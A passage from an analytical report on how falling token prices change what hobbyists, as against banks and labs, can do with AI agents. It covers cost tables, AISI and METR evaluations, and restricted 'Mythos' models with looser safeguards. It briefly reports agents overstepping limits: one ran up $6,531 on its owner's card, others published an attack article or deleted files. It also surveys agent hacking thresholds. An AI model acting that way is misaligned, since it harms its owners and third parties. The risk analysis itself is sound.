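The same scenario study expects open models to serve most of the market anyway. It estimates that the cost of training a model to match the previous frontier will fall from tens of millions of dollars to a few million by 2030, while the cost of a frontier training run will rise from about $1.5 billion to $18 billion or more. But the low figure assumes that developers can start from a good open model and distil from stronger ones, and US policy and the American labs are trying to restrict both.

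Anyone can keep a copy of Kimi K3, so people will be able to buy access to it for as long as some host finds it worth running, whatever happens to new releases.

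## Does a cheaper agent narrow the gap between small and large principals?

When tokens get cheaper, a hobbyist can pay for work that only a company could afford before, but the company's money goes further too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) examines how this affects the gap between them in the case of training costs, which were also falling fast. Training a program to label photos with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

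### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues treat a model's performance as a function of the money its developer invests in training:

**performance = f(investment)**

Each year, better chips and algorithms lower the cost of a given level of performance (the access effect) and increase the performance that a given investment buys (the performance effect).

They illustrate this with three developers whose budgets never change: a large company, a medium-sized one and an individual. At the start, none of them can build a model with some new ability. The large company can after one round of improvements, the medium-sized one after two and the individual after three. By then the large company's models are far past that level, so the individual keeps gaining abilities that the large company already had.

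When useful performance has a ceiling, those behind can catch up with the leader. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so cheaper computing barely helps the leader there.

In practice, leaders also have advantages that the simple model leaves out. They raise their spending every year, and they increasingly keep better algorithms to themselves. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023.

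### From training to running agents

If inference tokens get five times cheaper, a hobbyist's $200 buys five times as many, and so does a bank's $200,000. The bank can still buy a thousand times as many tokens as the hobbyist.

The analogy doesn't hold for the quality of a single run. A developer with little money can train only a weak model, but a hobbyist can rent the strongest public model on the day it comes out and spend a whole month's budget on one job. On that job, the hobbyist's agent may do as well as the bank's. The bank's advantage is mainly that it can run a thousand such jobs.

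Renting also leaves the provider in control. Pilz and colleagues note that a developer who sells access to a model can charge for it and add safeguards, but loses both abilities by publishing the parameters. The provider can favour small customers, as Anthropic and OpenAI do with their subscriptions.

### What extra spending buys at one date

The bank would have a further advantage if giving one agent more tokens made it much more capable. AISI's *More compute, more capability* tested agents on short cybersecurity tasks with different token budgets and measured their 80% time horizons, meaning the length of task that an agent completes four times out of five. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon of the strongest models from about 2 hours to 14, and that of a weaker recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

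This is less of a problem for small users than it seems, because large token budgets cost fairly little. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of an earlier round of AISI's tests, reports that an attempt with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and $60 at most. The table shows what such token budgets would cost in December 2026 with the token mix of the 84-step coding session. AISI and Epoch AI used other models, so the last column is only a guide to how Sol or Fable would perform.

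| Tokens for one attempt | Cost on GPT-6.2 Sol | Cost on Claude Fable 5.2 | What agents have done with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | $0.48 | $1.45 | Security tasks that take an expert about 2 hours |
| 50 million | $9.70 | $29 | Security tasks that take an expert about 14 hours |
| 1 billion | $193 | $580 | Progress on rebuilding a program that would take an engineer weeks |

A hobbyist can afford the whole range over which AISI measured those horizons. The budget starts to matter at around a billion tokens. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs rises almost in proportion to the time a person would need, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. A hobbyist can afford perhaps one attempt a month at a week-long task, while a bank can afford hundreds.

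A newer model also helps more than a bigger budget. In AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off and no special skill needed from the operator. But over the 18 months from GPT-4o to Opus 4.6, the average number of steps completed with 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 to 9.8. A hobbyist with this year's model should easily beat a company that spends ten times as much on a model from 18 months ago.

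The gains from spending vary a lot by type of work. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models much larger budgets than usual.

| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Average gain, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
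| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Part of the difference comes from whether the agent can tell that it has succeeded. When McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 25 points if the models learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 points if they did not. A reckless delegator gives no feedback, but some tasks supply it automatically, such as running a program's tests or trying a password. Extra spending should therefore help an unsupervised agent more with coding and hacking than with giving advice.

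METR's evidence gives less reason to expect large gains. METR reported in its July survey that agents' results usually level off sooner than people's as spending rises. It also cites AlphaCode, an early programming system, which solved over 15% of problems with 1,000 tries each and over 30% with a million, so spending a thousand times as much only about doubled the score.

The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they mostly cover different budgets. AISI's security tests cost at most $60 an attempt. METR's agents on the NanoGPT speedrun had up to $10,000, and even the best stopped being better value than a person at about $3,000. An agent can improve steeply as spending rises to $60 and still improve hardly at all beyond $3,000. Most of the models on the METR chart that Ord used were also older than AISI's, and older models tend to level off at lower budgets.

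If agents' performance does level off as spending rises, the bank gains little by spending more on one agent. But it can use the rest of its money to hire people, which a hobbyist can't afford to do.

### A run with 949 agent sessions

Anthropic's search for new enzymes is an example of a large agent run. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the company gave agents running Claude Mythos 5 a single brief to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. The agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, using 215.6 million tokens across 949 sessions. One agent carried out each task and another reviewed it.

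The agents scored 3,564 candidate families of partner genes and sent 19 reports to Anthropic's scientists. One report described an unknown enzyme system beside a run of DNA repeats, a layout that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. An agent had noticed the repeats while reading raw DNA. When Anthropic announced the find in September 2026, it did not know what the system does.

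Fable 5's list prices give a rough estimate of the run's cost, since Mythos 5 was essentially Fable 5 with looser safeguards. If the 215.6 million tokens include cached input, the run cost roughly $300 to $800, depending on the mix. If they don't, it cost about $12,000. The average session used 227,000 tokens, compared with 4.6 million in the coding session, which suggests that Anthropic excluded cached input. At Fable 5.2's prices, the $12,000 estimate would fall to about $4,800, or less than three months of an enthusiast's budget.

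Tokens were probably a small part of the total cost. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) explains that the company built its own laboratory and hired a team to train Claude in biology and run the experiments. People may also have done more of the search than the token count suggests. *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the result essentially the same as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic implied.

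### Models that a hobbyist cannot buy

A hobbyist with $12,000 still could not have repeated the run, because Anthropic does not sell Mythos models to the general public. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 is out*, explains that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos has looser ones and is available only through Anthropic's verification programmes for those two fields.

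For most work, the hobbyist has the same model as a verified laboratory. In cybersecurity and biology, the published scores overstate what the hobbyist gets, because Anthropic's benchmark table lists Mythos's results in the column headed Fable. Price cuts don't remove this barrier, which lasts until an open-weight model has similar skills. AISI estimates that this takes four to seven months for cybersecurity.

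The leading laboratories also have stronger models that they have not released to anyone. Outsiders can't measure that lead exactly, but there is evidence that it matters. METR's evaluators had access to the company's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises their main estimate, which is that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI doing AI research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

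Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Pilz and colleagues had suggested in 2023 that leading developers might use their best models as automated researchers, and so lower their own costs faster than anyone else's. A hobbyist benefits only when the leader releases the resulting model.

### Costs that do not fall with token prices

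Cheaper tokens lower the cost of an agent's thinking, coding and searching, but they don't lower wages, the price of laboratory work or the amount of money needed to make a large trade. They also don't give an agent legal standing, so it has to sign contracts and open accounts in somebody else's name.

In protein design, a hobbyist could afford the model's reasoning but not the chip time or the laboratory work. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports that Claude designed working binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target, for 14 of 15 targets. Two outside firms, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, had to make and test the proteins. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* adds that in one mode the models could use up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chips in a 48-hour session, which would be worth $25,000 even at $2 an hour.

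The next table applies the same distinction to a few other tasks. The entries are judgements about what would stop a hobbyist's agent, not measurements.

| Task | What cheaper tokens pay for | What else the agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking into unpatched computers | Almost all the work | A model that does not refuse |
| Fraud by message | Thousands of tailored conversations | Accounts that can receive the money |
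| Trading shares | Research and analysis | Capital and a brokerage account |
| Contributing to a software project | Writing and testing code | Maintainers willing to accept it |

An agent that earned 20% a year by trading would make $400 on a $2,000 account, however cheap its tokens were. Capital limits a dishonest agent much less, since fraud and theft use other people's money. Legal standing also limits agents less than it seems to, because a reckless owner lends it to the agent by sharing passwords that let it act in the owner's name. The agent on DN42 ran up $6,531 in charges on its owner's credit card this way.

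As tokens get cheaper, the other costs make up more of the bill. If experiments on rented chips make up 80% of the cost, as they roughly did in METR's speedrun tests, making tokens ten times cheaper lowers the total by only 18%. The fivefold to tenfold annual fall in token prices is therefore a poor guide to what a hobbyist will be able to do next year in work like this, though it is a good guide for breaking into unpatched computers.

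### If danger depends on relative strength

Some harms require an agent to beat an opponent. Pilz and colleagues call this zero-sum competition. Their examples are share trading, where a slightly faster program can take most of the profit, and lawsuits, where each side tries to defeat the other's argument. An attack on a well-defended bank is similar. The bank can buy stronger models than a hobbyist, get them earlier and run them all the time.

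A price cut then changes little, because the bank's costs fall by the same factor. Pilz and colleagues point out that a large defender can run many more copies even if models stop improving. This is the best argument for not worrying much about small users, and it holds however cheap agents become.

It depends on defenders using their advantage. They can fail to, as when GLM 5.3 built working attacks on Firefox from fixes that users had not yet received. Pilz and colleagues also expect legal obstacles. A defensive agent may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval, and protecting people from manipulation might mean reading their private messages. Many possible victims are also individuals or small charities with no more money than the hobbyist.

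### If danger depends on an absolute threshold

Other harms require only that an agent be good enough. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, give a mathematical account of when small spenders catch up. They compare two developers whose effective computing grows by different factors each year, *a* for the small one and *b* for the large one, from the same starting point C₀. If P is the measure of performance, the gap after *t* years is:

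**gap = P(bᵗ × C₀) − P(aᵗ × C₀)**

The gap provably shrinks to zero whenever P has an upper limit, even though the large developer's compute always grows faster. If P has no upper limit, the gap closes only when P grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute.

Their example is two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants each piece to be correct. The success rate can't exceed 100%, so eventually a cheap model serves this engineer as well as an expensive one. The other wants the agent to take on the longest jobs it can. Job length has no maximum, so this engineer will always prefer the model with more computing power behind it.

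Once a hobbyist's agent can reliably break into a home router with a known flaw, a better agent adds nothing, and the router's owner probably has no agent defending it. The article MJ Rathbun published attacking Scott Shambaugh also needed no more than an adequate model. Deleting files by accident doesn't take a better one either. The same may be true in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very good protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a slightly weaker one, though the attacker would still need a laboratory.

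The number of people who can afford an ability matters most for harms that one person can cause alone. Suppose each user of some ability has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster with it. If 40,000 people have the ability, the chance of at least one disaster in a year is about 4%. If the price falls until all the roughly 4 million US households that pay for AI can afford it, the chance is 98%. The one-in-a-million figure is invented, but a similar jump happens for any rare event when the number of people rises a hundredfold.

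The main weakness of this argument is that thresholds can move. Patching a flaw makes attacks that exploit it useless, so an ability that is dangerous today may be harmless by the time hobbyists can afford it. This applies to software that updates itself, but not to human bodies or old equipment that nobody maintains.

Better models also don't settle the matter by misbehaving less often. Fogelson and colleagues note that the share of runs in which an agent misbehaves can't rise above 100%, but the damage from each one can keep growing as agents become more capable:

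**expected harm = share of runs that go wrong × damage per run**

If the share halves and the damage triples every year, expected harm rises by 50% a year. This applies directly to reckless delegators, who give more capable agents the same wide permissions.

The threshold account fits reckless delegators better than the attacker-defender contest does. None of the four private runs described earlier depended on outdoing a defender. Relative strength matters more for people who set out to attack a bank or a government, which people rarely do out of carelessness alone.

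### Using the lead time

Under both accounts, the time between a leader's discovery of a dangerous ability and its arrival at hobbyist prices is valuable. Pilz and colleagues recommend that leading developers use it to test what their models can do, tell governments what they find, and build defences with models that attackers don't have yet. They also advise developers not to publish the parameters of their most advanced models. Governments could restrict physical inputs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, and where attackers have a lasting advantage, they might have to limit the spread of the ability itself.

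Anthropic's verification programmes follow some of this advice by giving security and biology professionals a less restricted model than the public gets. The value of the head start depends on the defence. Four to seven months is long enough to patch a browser, but probably not to replace old equipment in hospitals.

Pilz and colleagues add that frontier developers' lead may shrink if they put safety ahead of new capabilities. A joint pause would work only while few others could develop those capabilities, and falling costs would steadily increase the number who could.
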